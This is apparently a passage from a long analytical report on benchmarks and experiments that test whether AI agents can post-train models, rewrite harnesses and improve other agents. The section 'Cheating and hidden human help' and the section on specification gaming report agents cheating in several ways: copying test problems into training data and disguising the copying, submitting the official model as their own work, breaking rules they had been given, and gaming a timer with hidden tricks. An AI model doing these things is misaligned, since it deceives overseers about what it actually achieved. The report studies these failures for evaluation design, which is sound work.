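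The agents' results are compared with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which averaged 51.1%. The base models averaged 7.5% before post-training. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, reached 23.2%. The version of *PostTrainBench* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 27.9% for the best agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored only 9.9%, so scores were rising quickly. All of these agents are now old, and in November *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system built specially for post-training, included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol among its baselines on the same test.

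The rise from 7.5% overstates how capable the early agents were. A base model often produces the right answer but in the wrong format, which is why the untrained models scored below random guessing on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When Rank and colleagues added a few worked examples to the base models' prompts, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%, only 5.1 points below Opus 4.6.

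The benchmark's weights make it possible to see where those 5.1 points came from. Each test counts in proportion to

1 ÷ (official tuned score − base score)

so a test on which official tuning gained little counts for more. Function calling, in which a model has to write a correct command for a piece of software, has a weight of about 7.5%. On that test Opus 4.6's models averaged 75.9%, and the base models with examples 1.7%. The difference adds 74.2 × 0.075, or about 5.5 points, to the average, which is slightly more than the whole lead. On the other six tests taken together, ten hours of work by the best agent left the models about half a point worse than a few examples would have.

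The few-example baseline is the most useful control in the experiment because it separates improvement in ability from learning the expected answer format. A direct test could include a similar check by giving the parent model the best available prompt and harness before comparing it with the successor.

Agents sometimes beat the official versions. One trained Gemma to 89% on function calling, where Google's version scored 67%, and another trained SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face, to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. The official developers had used thousands of chip-hours, but they were building a single model for conversation, coding, safety and much else, while each agent was training for one test. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes the combined score as a reflection of broad post-training competence. The score covers a range of skills, but it comes from 28 specialist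 models. No agent had to make one model good at all seven tests, although improving one skill without damaging another is a large part of real post-training.

More time would probably not have closed the gap. Opus 4.5's scores stopped improving after about five hours, many agents quit long before the deadline, and in a trial with a 20-hour limit agents often stopped before the tenth hour. The agents also used conventional methods. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and spent their effort revising the data and settings. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second step. Rank and colleagues think matching the official versions would probably require reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or new methods.

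Jack Clark was interested in the benchmark because most earlier tests of AI research covered supporting components or the training of base models. The March figures fit both of his judgments in *ImportAI 449*, that language models can "somewhat" refine other models for new tasks and that the growth in their ability is startling.

### Cheating and hidden human help

The best agent, Opus 4.6, also broke the rules most often, and the judge flagged 12 of its 84 runs (14%). In one case it copied test problems into the training data and added a suffix to the function names, making the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official tuned model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that the rules barred it from generating training data with OpenAI's service. About four and a half hours and several failures later it did so anyway, probably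 because the rule was no longer in its working memory. A frontier test would last months, so its rules need to stay in the agents' working memory throughout, and the software should enforce them where it can.

Anthropic did similar work on a much stronger model. In its August 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten specific failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Cheating occurred in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. That is far below Opus 4.6's rate on PostTrainBench, but the tasks and checks differed, so the figures don't show that agents had become more honest. The study's main advantage for a test designer is that an improvement to an early Opus 4.8 is much closer to mattering at the frontier than an improvement to a model with four billion parameters. But because the ten failures were chosen in advance, Sonnet 5 didn't have to decide what to fix, which is often the hardest decision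 in post-training.

Giving an agent only one stage of the work can also obscure what people did around that stage. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, had an agent choose the data mixture for a model that handles images and text. Before the agent started, staff wrote its tools, prepared the training code and trained a baseline for comparison. They also froze the training and scoring files, and the system stopped if the agent changed them. The agent then worked mostly without help, though people paused it for repairs when the surrounding software broke. A log that began when the agent started would omit most of the human work.

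The same problem affects newer results on PostTrainBench. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised scores by adding structure to the agent's work. One, DataMaster, organises the search for data as a tree of alternatives and stores the lessons from each attempt. Another, AutoTrainess, gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training and testing, which *TrainExplorer* says include human training expertise. When such a system does better, some of the gain is due to the people who wrote the procedures.

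The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, and 7.7% is barely above the score without training. Even a shared harness may therefore favour one developer model over another, so comparing them in several harnesses is safer.

### Letting a model work on itself

In PostTrainBench the agent is far stronger than the model it trains, whereas *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, improve itself. The model began with a harness that offered only a command line and a way to summarise its own history. It could rewrite the harness, train new weights or do both, and each accepted version ran the next round. Every run had up to ten rounds of three hours on a cluster with 64 A800 chips. People wrote the instructions and ran the supporting services but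 didn't choose the methods.

The most open instructions asked only for a more capable system without losses elsewhere. Other runs named a broad area to improve, such as reasoning, knowledge or agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools). In all of these runs, the model didn't know what the final tests were and received no scores from them.

| Goal | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) | New weights? |
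|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% | |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% | No |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% | Yes |
| Agentic | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% | No |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% | Yes |

Each run with a named goal improved on at least one test of that goal. The knowledge run is the best example of one version building on another. The system first changed its harness, which raised its factual score from 82% to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained new weights on them, and the score reached 88%. Meanwhile, its score on science questions fell by 12 points.

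The model trained new weights only in the knowledge and reasoning runs. The simple average of the four test scores changed by only 0.1 points in the knowledge run and fell by 0.9 in the reasoning run. It rose by 0.8 in the open run, which changed only the harness, and by 5.5 in the agentic run. Four runs are too few to conclude that training did harm, but there is little evidence in them that this model could train a generally better successor.

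Qu and colleagues repeated the same four goals with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as outside improvers, bringing the total to twelve runs. All twelve ended below the starting system on at least one test, and ten ended lower on the command-line tasks. One reason is that the controller checked that a new version would load and run, but not that it was better, so a worse version could take over. A company would add a test for lower scores before each handover, which would require more computing and give the model one more score to game.

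Some of the changes are small enough to be luck. The open run's gain in mathematics was one more problem out of 30, and the agentic run's gain on the command line was two more tasks out of 89. The knowledge run's gain of 30 correct answers out of 500 is harder to attribute to luck. Feedback didn't reliably help. When the model could request its score on the factual test during the run, it finished at 65.6%, more than 16 points below where it started.

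The stronger models were not consistently better than Qwen at improving Qwen. GPT-6 Astra, which has far more general ability, did better on some tests and worse on others. However, Astra used between 3.9 and 7.0 of its 30 hours in the twelve runs, and Sol little more than one, while Qwen used at least 24.9. Neither outside model produced new weights. The comparison therefore does not separate skill at improving AI systems from the tendency to keep working. In a direct test, a developer model might likewise declare the job finished with most of its budget unused. The experimenters should decide beforehand whether to tell it to continue, and treat every arm the same way.

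The starting system is also a weak control because its harness was deliberately poor, so some of the improvement might have come from installing any ordinary harness. Adding an arm with an unmodified, widely used harness would show how much of the improvement could be due to the model's own research.

### Six stages tested separately

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of the development process. It gives an agent six jobs: pretraining, "mid-training" (further training that prepares a base model for reinforcement learning), reinforcement learning, running a finished model efficiently, building a harness, and managing a cluster. The agent starts from minimal code, has no internet access, and gets between 4 and 12 hours for each job. The job with the most hardware uses 16 GB300 chips, and the training jobs use four.

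For each job, the agent competes with established software or a published recipe on the same hardware. The Singularity-Index averages the six ratios of the agent's score to the reference score, inverting the ratio for pretraining because a lower score is better there. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 1.25, while the other ten combinations of model and harness averaged 0.60.

| Stage | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Reference | Ratio |
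|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Perplexity, a measure of prediction error | 12.77 | 14.17 | 1.11 |
| Mid-training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 31.9% | 17.5% | 1.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | Coding tasks solved | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.99 |
| Running a model | Simulated income per chip-hour | $11.52 | $8.18 | 1.41 |
| Harness | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 | 1.07 |
| Cluster management | Service score | 0.510 | 0.460 | 1.11 |

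More than half of the margin above 1 comes from mid-training, and the median ratio is 1.11. That is still striking, particularly for software such as SGLang, which a large community of engineers has refined. But results varied widely among agents. Six of the eleven attempts to build a system for running a model scored zero, and in mid-training four agents did worse than if they had skipped the stage.

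Opus 5, the previous model, scored 0.80. Nearly half of the rise to 1.25 came from the system for running a model, where simulated income rose from $1.47 to $11.52. The ratio rose only from 1.10 to 1.11 in pretraining and from 0.96 to 0.99 in reinforcement learning. Because most of the increase came from elsewhere, a company that saw the index rise by more than half might overestimate how much its latest model had improved at training successors.

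Zhou and colleagues call the references human baselines, but they are more like reruns of published recipes than human teams doing the same task. An agent can adapt its work to the exact chips, data and time limit, whereas a published recipe was mostly fixed beforehand. In mid-training, for example, Opus 5.5 drew 97% of its text from examples of step-by-step reasoning, a good choice just before a short course of reinforcement learning. Human specialists with the same 12 hours might have done the same. A score above 1 therefore shows that an agent can improve on published recipes, but not whether it can beat the people who would otherwise do the job. The agent may also have memorised much of the reference software, which is public.

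Agents told to cheat found ways to do so on all six tasks in the usual evaluation software. The team built a new system that stopped every attack the team tried.

The six jobs are separate, so a weak decision in one stage can't damage the next. Mid-training starts from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B rather than the model from the pretraining job, and reinforcement learning starts from yet another model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills to reach the "singularity", which they define as the ability to improve every phase of an agent's life cycle recursively. Good results on separate jobs are a reason to test this claim, but the agent would still have to make the parts work together.

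A next step that would take little compute is to connect the training stages. An agent could pretrain a model, mid-train it and then apply reinforcement learning, dividing a total of 36 hours on four chips (144 chip-hours) among the stages as it chose. It would have to decide whether another hour of pretraining would improve the final model more than another hour of later training. The control could be the published recipes run in sequence. A model of this size might solve almost no coding tasks, so the final evaluation would need easier tasks.

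### What changes at full size

Even routine hardware faults are rare in a small test. Suppose each chip has one serious fault every 50,000 hours (an invented rate). Four chips running for 12 hours would have about a 0.1% chance of a fault. A frontier run on 100,000 chips for 120 days would have about 5,760 faults, or one every half hour. A project of Mirendil's size, spending $10 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, would buy four million chip-hours and have about 80 faults. That is enough to show whether agents can recover from routine failures, but probably not whether they can recover from those that arise when tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results.

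A small training job can have a surplus of data where a larger one would have a shortage. In the mid-training job, the agent could choose from about 700 billion tokens (short fragments of text), and no agent used more than 13.2 billion, so it could discard 98% of the collection. With about 53 times the budget, a similar recipe would need every token. A frontier developer often has to find or create more good data, and a test with a large surplus gives the agent no practice at that.

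Small models can also learn from the outputs of much stronger ones, which is called distillation. An agent training a four-billion-parameter model could ask a frontier model for worked solutions or write them itself, and Rank and colleagues expect distillation to be one way to raise scores. A model that is building the world's best model has no stronger model to learn from. Mirendil chose to avoid distillation, so its project is closer to frontier development in this respect. Other teams could adopt the same restriction, and the only drawback would be a lower score.

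A small base model also has more left to fix than a frontier model. The first several points on PostTrainBench came from teaching models to answer in the right format, which a frontier model already does. Even a large gain may not carry over to production models, as Anthropic found when it tried to transfer its agents' April result. A small test can also reject an idea that would help at a larger size. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage, for example, grows with size.

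Zhou and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier benchmarks, that tests on small models and single chips provide little information about integrated systems at realistic scale. Their own benchmark only partly avoids this problem. Agents have to run a model with 320 billion parameters, but the best three models that agents pretrained had fewer than 1.5 billion.

A failed small-scale test is more reliable evidence about full-scale training than a successful one. If a developer model can't improve a small model when it has clear instructions and a quick score, it probably can't improve a large one without them. The exception is when it fails because of something specific to the small test, such as a ten-hour limit that is too short for a careful method. Designers can check whether the limit caused the failure by giving a few runs much more time. A longer limit seems unlikely to have changed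 the result on PostTrainBench, since so many agents stopped early.

Experimenters can test whether a success with small models carries over to larger ones by training the old and new recipes at several sizes, as in the scaling-law method described earlier, without letting agents or people adjust the recipes between sizes. They should include a few recipes that did worse on the small models, since one of them may do best on the large ones.

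Mirendil has already started part of this experiment. When it announced Mirendil-Base, a larger version was about 80% through its training and a still larger one about 19%. 杨 reports that their progress matched the company's expectations for scaling. If Mirendil releases the finished models or lets outsiders test them, the results will show whether the work that one researcher and a group of agents did on a small budget carries over to larger models. Somebody will also have to train a control at the larger sizes to measure how much the agents contributed.

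## Testing whether the improved system is a better improver

Training makes every attempt slow, even with a small model. Experimenters can avoid training by keeping the model's weights fixed and letting an agent rewrite the harness, which is ordinary computer code. They can then run the swap test quickly by giving the rewritten agent and its predecessor the same agent to improve and comparing the results.

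### How AIDE² rewrites an agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026) describes AIDE², a system of this kind that the company Weco AI built. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to raise, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. The agent sees a public score as it works, then submits one program, which Weco scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score across three kinds of task: training models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses.

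In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one. If the new version gets a higher grade, the next step edits that version. Every version has the same budget for each task, so none can get a higher grade by spending more. The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

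Weco started from a deliberately simple agent, AIDE₀. Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Weco then tested four agents on benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85. The margins are one standard error.

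| Agent | Optimisation contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | Research code (FML-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

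AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear on the optimisation contests but no larger than the noise on the machine-learning contests and research code. The weather result comes from one task and three runs. AIDE₈₅ clearly beat AIDE₄₇ only on the optimisation contests, so the last two rewrites did little to improve performance on the other three.

The improvements are sensible engineering. AIDE₀ keeps refining its highest-scoring program and includes the whole history of its work in each prompt. AIDE₈₅ pursues several approaches and includes only a short summary, which makes its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. It also games its scores less, as a separate set of tasks showed. The share of programs that looked fast in isolation but lost most of their advantage or crashed in real use fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built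 agent.

However, the human-built agent ran the outer loop for all eight days, and the agents it improved never edited anything in that loop. The run therefore shows that an improver designed by people can make another agent better several times over, but not that the improved agent is good at improving agents.

### The ignition test

Weco tested this with what it calls an ignition test. Weco would put a discovered agent in charge of the outer loop only if that agent ran the loop better than the agent that had produced it. It chose AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps of the original run. Both arms started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be improved. AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting in one arm, and the human-built agent did it in the other. Each arm had three independent runs of 50 steps.

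The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇'s average got close to its final level after about 20 steps, whereas the human-built agent's took about 40. Weco considers both comparisons inconclusive because each arm had only three runs, and their results varied.

The difference in speed is worth following up because the tasks or the fixed model may limit how high any grade can go. Two improvers of different ability could then reach the same final grade and differ only in how long they took. A repeat of the test should set a target grade beforehand and count the steps needed to reach it.

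The human-built agent is also a strong baseline. Weco didn't try AIDE₀ in the outer loop, so AIDE₄₇ could be a much better improver than AIDE₀, the agent it descended from, and still only tie with the human-built agent. A third arm with AIDE₀ in the outer loop would measure that progress and make the experiment 50% larger.

Both loops are noisy. An agent may do well on a task by luck, and if the outer loop accepts a bad rewrite because of a lucky grade, every later step builds on the mistake. Extra steps in the same run can't average this out, so the experimenters have to repeat whole runs, which would be expensive.

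If final grades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, a figure invented for illustration, three runs per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.03, which is 40% of the original run's total gain. Detecting a difference of 0.005 with the same reliability would take about 63 runs per arm, or 126 in total. Doing these one after another at the original run's pace would take 504 days.

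Weco says the final agent from each run would also need testing on the outside benchmarks. Three of those have spending limits that add up to $875 per agent, or about $110,000 for 126 agents. Grading the 6,300 rewrites would cost far more, about $3.2 million if each grading cost $500, the limit for testing one agent on ALE-Bench. That is prohibitive for many research groups, but a leading laboratory could easily afford it, since it is less than 0.1% of the lower cost estimate for one arm of a frontier test.

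### Judging an agent by its descendants

Weco chose AIDE₄₇ for the ignition test because it had the highest grade, but the best research agent may not be the best improver. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents that edit their own code. It assumes that an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself, because self-improvement is itself a coding task.

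Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, dispute this. They found that a high-scoring agent could have descendants that stopped improving, while a weaker one could found a line that went much further. Their system takes part of its name from the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the system estimates each agent's promise from its descendants' results:

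estimated promise = tests passed ÷ tests taken

The counts include the agent and all its descendants so far. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 9 of 30, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 33 of 50. A itself scores higher than B, 60% against 40%. But A's estimated promise is 42% (21 of 50) and B's is 59% (41 of 70), so the system would usually develop B further. The choice is partly random so that agents with few results are still sometimes chosen.

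To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues looked back at finished searches and recorded the best score among each agent's descendants. They excluded the branch containing that best descendant from the estimate, so that the estimate didn't include the score it was meant to predict. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| How the method rates an agent | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
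|---|---|---|
| Own performance (SICA, an earlier system) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Descendants' results (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Both benchmarks consist of programming problems. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without this weighting, the new method's advantage nearly disappears on SWE-bench Verified (0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41) but grows on Polyglot. An agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform.

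The new method also found slightly better agents. Its score on the 60 tasks rose from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%. The difference is two tasks, which could easily be luck. The saving in computing time is more impressive, at 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231.

Descendants' scores are useful for deciding which agent to develop next, but they can't replace a swap test. Each descendant inherits its parent's code, so an excellent coding agent that made only harmless, useless edits would still have high-scoring descendants. An agent with many descendants also has more chances of a lucky high score. To separate skill at improving agents from the benefit of inherited code, the experimenters would have to give every candidate the same separate agent to improve. They should include a few candidates whose own scores are mediocre.

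### Reusing a benchmark

A self-improving system usually checks every change against the same set of tests, which leads it to accept some changes that don't help. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) calls these false promotions and identifies three causes. Picking the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and more rounds bring more chances of a mistake. The system also bases new proposals on earlier results from the same tests, so its changes gradually fit those particular questions. Ordinary statistical corrections address the first two causes, but they assume that the candidates don't depend on earlier test results.

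Sun and colleagues measured the effect by having a small language model improve a program that classifies land by its forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They checked each accepted change on 50,000 separate examples, which the system never used, to see whether the change had really helped. When the system chose between proposals using 2,000 test examples, the simplest rule, which kept whichever proposal scored best, made 75 false promotions in 30 runs, about 19% of all the changes it accepted. The worst rule had a rate of 20.7%. With 10,000 test examples, the simplest rule still made 71 false promotions.

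Their remedy, REUSE, tells the system only whether it has accepted a proposal and never reveals the score. Later proposals can then depend on the tests only through the history of acceptances. With *K* proposals per round, the number of possible histories before round *t* that contain *p* acceptances is

(*t* − 1 choose *p*) × *K*^*p*

REUSE sets its standard of evidence high enough to cover every possible history of accepted proposals. By round 100, with eight proposals per round and three accepted so far, there are about 80 million such histories. In the experiment, REUSE made no false promotions. It accepted only 3.2 changes per run, compared with 13 under the simplest rule, yet the final programs were almost equally good, with gains of 7.02 and 7.04 percentage points. The simplest rule's false promotions hardly harmed the final programs, but they made the number of improvements look much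 larger than it was.

Agent benchmarks are often too small for such a strict rule. Suppose a test has 60 tasks, each round has eight proposals, and the permitted risk of any false promotion in the whole run is 5%. If REUSE uses half of each comparison's share of that risk for the promotion test, a first-round proposal that solved ten more tasks and lost none would narrowly fail. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's entire gain on its 60 tasks was ten tasks.

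All three causes could affect AIDE², because the outer-loop agent saw every earlier grade and the same hidden tests determined whether each of the 99 rewrites was accepted. By the calculation given earlier, a loop in which no rewrite helped would accept about four of 99, and it would accept seven or more about one time in nine. The seven acceptances are therefore weak evidence of seven improvements. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence that the final agent improved, so an ignition test needs outside benchmarks too.

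### How often researchers make the comparison

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 20 of them (22%) ran the complete process at least twice and audited the results. Another 66 reported a single run or didn't give the number of runs.

Of the 90, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. Nearly all of these made some comparison, and the result usually favoured the new system, but few designs could support the claim.

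| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, identical start, matched budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, identical start, budgets not stated to be equal | 3 |
| Improver allowed to change, compared with one held fixed | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Holding the improver fixed in one arm shows whether letting it change helps over a whole run. But the two arms soon have different systems to work on, so this design can't replace a swap test. Three of the four studies with the right design found that the later improver was better. In the fourth, which tested a system called STOP, the improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

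The census covers only papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. It therefore misses similar work under other names, and most of the records it found were less than two months old. Chen and colleagues also looked at 20 established works chosen by another survey, nearly all from outside their search. Eight of those works claim a better improver, but only STOP tested this from identical starting points with matched budgets.

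An AI assistant did most of the initial classification, and it made many mistakes. When people rechecked a random sample, a third reader sided with the human coder in 174 of 177 disagreements with the assistant. Only 14% of studies in that sample had audited repeat runs, so the true figure may be lower than the census's 22%. Someone other than the authors separately checked the improver comparisons, which makes the figure of 4 in 26 more reliable, but with so few studies the 95% interval runs from 6% to 34%. The census counts only what the papers report, so it would miss a proper comparison that a team ran but left out of its paper.

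### From better code to better weights

If a larger ignition test found that AIDE₄₇ improved agents faster than its predecessor did, better harnesses would help produce still better ones, at least for a while. A developer model also works through a harness, so a better harness might help it do better research on its successor.

The result would not show that the agent could train a better model. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* notes that the Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the model operates but not the model's knowledge. The benefit of a better harness may also shrink as models improve. AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on the optimisation contests with each of three models, but on the machine-learning contests Claude Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness. AIDE₀ was weaker partly because its prompts sometimes exceeded the model's limit and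 ended the run, a problem that a stronger model or a human engineer could have prevented.

Changing a model's weights is also harder research than changing its harness. An agent can try a new harness for a few dollars and restore the old one if it fails. A new training recipe needs a training run before anyone can judge it, and improving one skill can damage another, as happened when Qwen3.8-27B trained itself to answer factual questions. One of the four well-designed comparisons in the census, from a system called MASS, tested two generations of a model as improvers, and the later generation did better. But the gains were in scores given by AI judges, and results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

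A negative result wouldn't rule out progress through training. Rewriting a harness may reach a limit because the model inside it stays the same, and better weights could raise that limit.

A small experiment could test whether a harness's improvement at research carries over to training models. The experimenters could give AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ the same frontier model and have each post-train copies of one small base model under PostTrainBench's limits. If AIDE₈₅ repeatedly produced better models, the improvement would have carried over. If the two did equally well, that would be a reason not to treat success at rewriting harnesses as evidence about training successors.

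## Using fixed research tasks as proxies

The cheapest substitute for a direct test is a fixed research task that does not produce a successor. Experimenters give an agent a bounded problem, a limit on time or tokens, and a score to raise, then compare its result with what people have already achieved. An attempt can cost a few dollars and finish within a day, so a team can test each new model several times.

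Two early examples are MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past data-science contests, and RE-Bench, seven research-engineering problems on which agents and human experts work under time limits. According to Clark, the best score on MLE-Bench rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

Newer tasks differ mainly in how much people work out before the agent starts. In the narrowest tasks, the agent only has to make a working program faster, while in the broadest it has to decide which experiments would answer a question. Building a successor involves both kinds of work.

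### Speeding up a training program

Fulcrum had imagined many Opus 4.8 agents training Mythos, but chose a problem it could afford. The agent has to write a program that trains an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, as quickly as possible on one A100 chip. Fulcrum gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 five runs each, with 100 million tokens per run, tools for running code and no internet access. Fable started from the company Hiverge's record program, which took 1.98 seconds. The other two models could not improve on that program, so they started from the previous record, Keller Jordan's airbench, which took 2.59 seconds.

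Fable's best program took 1.828 seconds, 7.6% less than the record. Its main idea was to begin training on images shrunk to 24 pixels square, then move to 28 and finally to the full 32. A 24-pixel image has 56% as many pixels as a full one, so the early steps take much less computation, although the program needs slightly more of them. Engineers had long used this method on ImageNet, a larger image collection, but it was missing from the public CIFAR-10 records. Four of the five Fable runs used some form of it. Applying a known method where nobody has tried it is a modest kind of invention, but a developer model could probably improve a training recipe a good deal that way.

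Opus 4.8 thought of the same method in its first run, but wrongly claimed that a known program already used it and never tried it. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training. Fulcrum had lengthened their starting program to 10.5 passes through the data so that it would reliably reach 94%, and every run cut this to between 9 and 9.75. Part of their gain therefore came from removing extra training that Fulcrum had added.

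The timer used during the runs recorded improvements of 22.0% for Fable, 22.9% for Opus 4.8 and 23.4% for GPT 5.5. These figures don't compare the models fairly, because Fable had the harder starting point and all three figures include changes that gamed the timer. Fable's improvement fell to 7.6% when Fulcrum regraded the programs. Gaming does not explain the whole drop, because Fulcrum also used a different timer and ran each program 200 times instead of 4 to 16.

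### How gaming distorts the score

Specification gaming means raising the score in a way the task's author did not intend. Fable moved the preparation of the images to before the timer started. If that had been allowed, its best program would have taken 1.766 seconds, a 10.7% improvement. Choosing faster machines could have reduced the time to 1.726 seconds, a 12.7% improvement. Fable also made the program wait 60 seconds before the timed part so that the chip could cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds. Fulcrum corrected for these tricks by including preparation in every program's time and averaging over many machines, but it could correct only for the tricks it noticed.

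Gaming can distort a trend even more than a single score. Fable gamed the timer more often and more cleverly than the two older models. If each new model is better at both research and gaming, scores will rise faster than research ability. A correction that was adequate for one model may also be too weak for the next.

Some of the gaming began just after the software prompted Fable to continue. In one run, Fable stopped with half its tokens unused. The software sent its standard instruction to keep improving, and Fable then came up with the cooling trick. Requiring a developer model to use its whole budget may therefore produce more gaming instead of more research.

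METR (2026) had similar trouble in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon it measured depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

Anthropic's task of speeding up the code that trains a small model is an even purer test of optimisation. The code runs on ordinary processors, and Claude's version has to pass the same correctness checks. Claude's speedup rose from about 3 times to 52 times. Clark reports that, in between, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 16.5 times in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 reached 30 times in February 2026.

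On the same scale, Fable's CIFAR-10 program achieves a speedup of only 1.08 times, largely because experts had already refined the program it started from. Experts have also spent years refining frontier companies' own training code, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much a developer model would improve that code.

The human baseline for Anthropic's task is a skilled researcher taking four to eight hours to reach a fourfold improvement. Anthropic describes Claude as superhuman at this kind of optimisation, which is a reasonable claim about speed. But the baseline doesn't measure how far a person would get in a month, so it can't show whether Claude finds improvements that people would miss.

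Steps that don't speed up also limit the benefit, as they do in the timetable for a frontier test. If running the training code took half of an experiment's time before any speedup, raising the code's speedup from 16.5 times to 52 times would let a laboratory run only 4% more experiments.

### Rewriting a training algorithm

Faster code lets a company run more experiments, whereas a better training algorithm gets more capability from each run. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects ten research projects, each with its own method of training or modifying a model. The agent has four hours on one B300 chip to read the code, rewrite it and test its ideas on a quick substitute score. Chi and colleagues then take only the agent's source code, without any trained weights or notes, and run it from scratch for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent could never access scores the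 resulting model.

This resembles the decision to begin a final training run, when the developer has only small trials to go on and can't adjust anything once the long run starts. Chi and colleagues also include a proper control by running each project's original code on the same hardware, with the same time limit and evaluator. They don't test human researchers, so the study can't show what one would have achieved in the same four hours.

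The ten projects use different measures, which Chi and colleagues convert to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Above the original, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) ÷ (perfect − original)

On a puzzle task where the original method solves 17% of the puzzles, an agent whose method solves 23.4% scores 0.1 + 0.9 × (6.4 ÷ 83), or about 0.17.

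Six systems, run at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent left the project worse than it found it or produced no usable model. The scale partly explains the low averages, because a perfect result is impossible in practice on some tasks. For instance, no model predicts text without error. The individual tasks are easier to interpret. The last column below counts attempts with a rounded score above 0.100.

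| Task | Measure | Original algorithm | Best attempt | Attempts that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a coding model | Problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 of 29 |
| Distilling a reasoning model | Mathematics problems solved | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 of 29 |
| Reinforcement learning over many steps | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 17 of 29 |
| Removing weights from a model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 of 29 |

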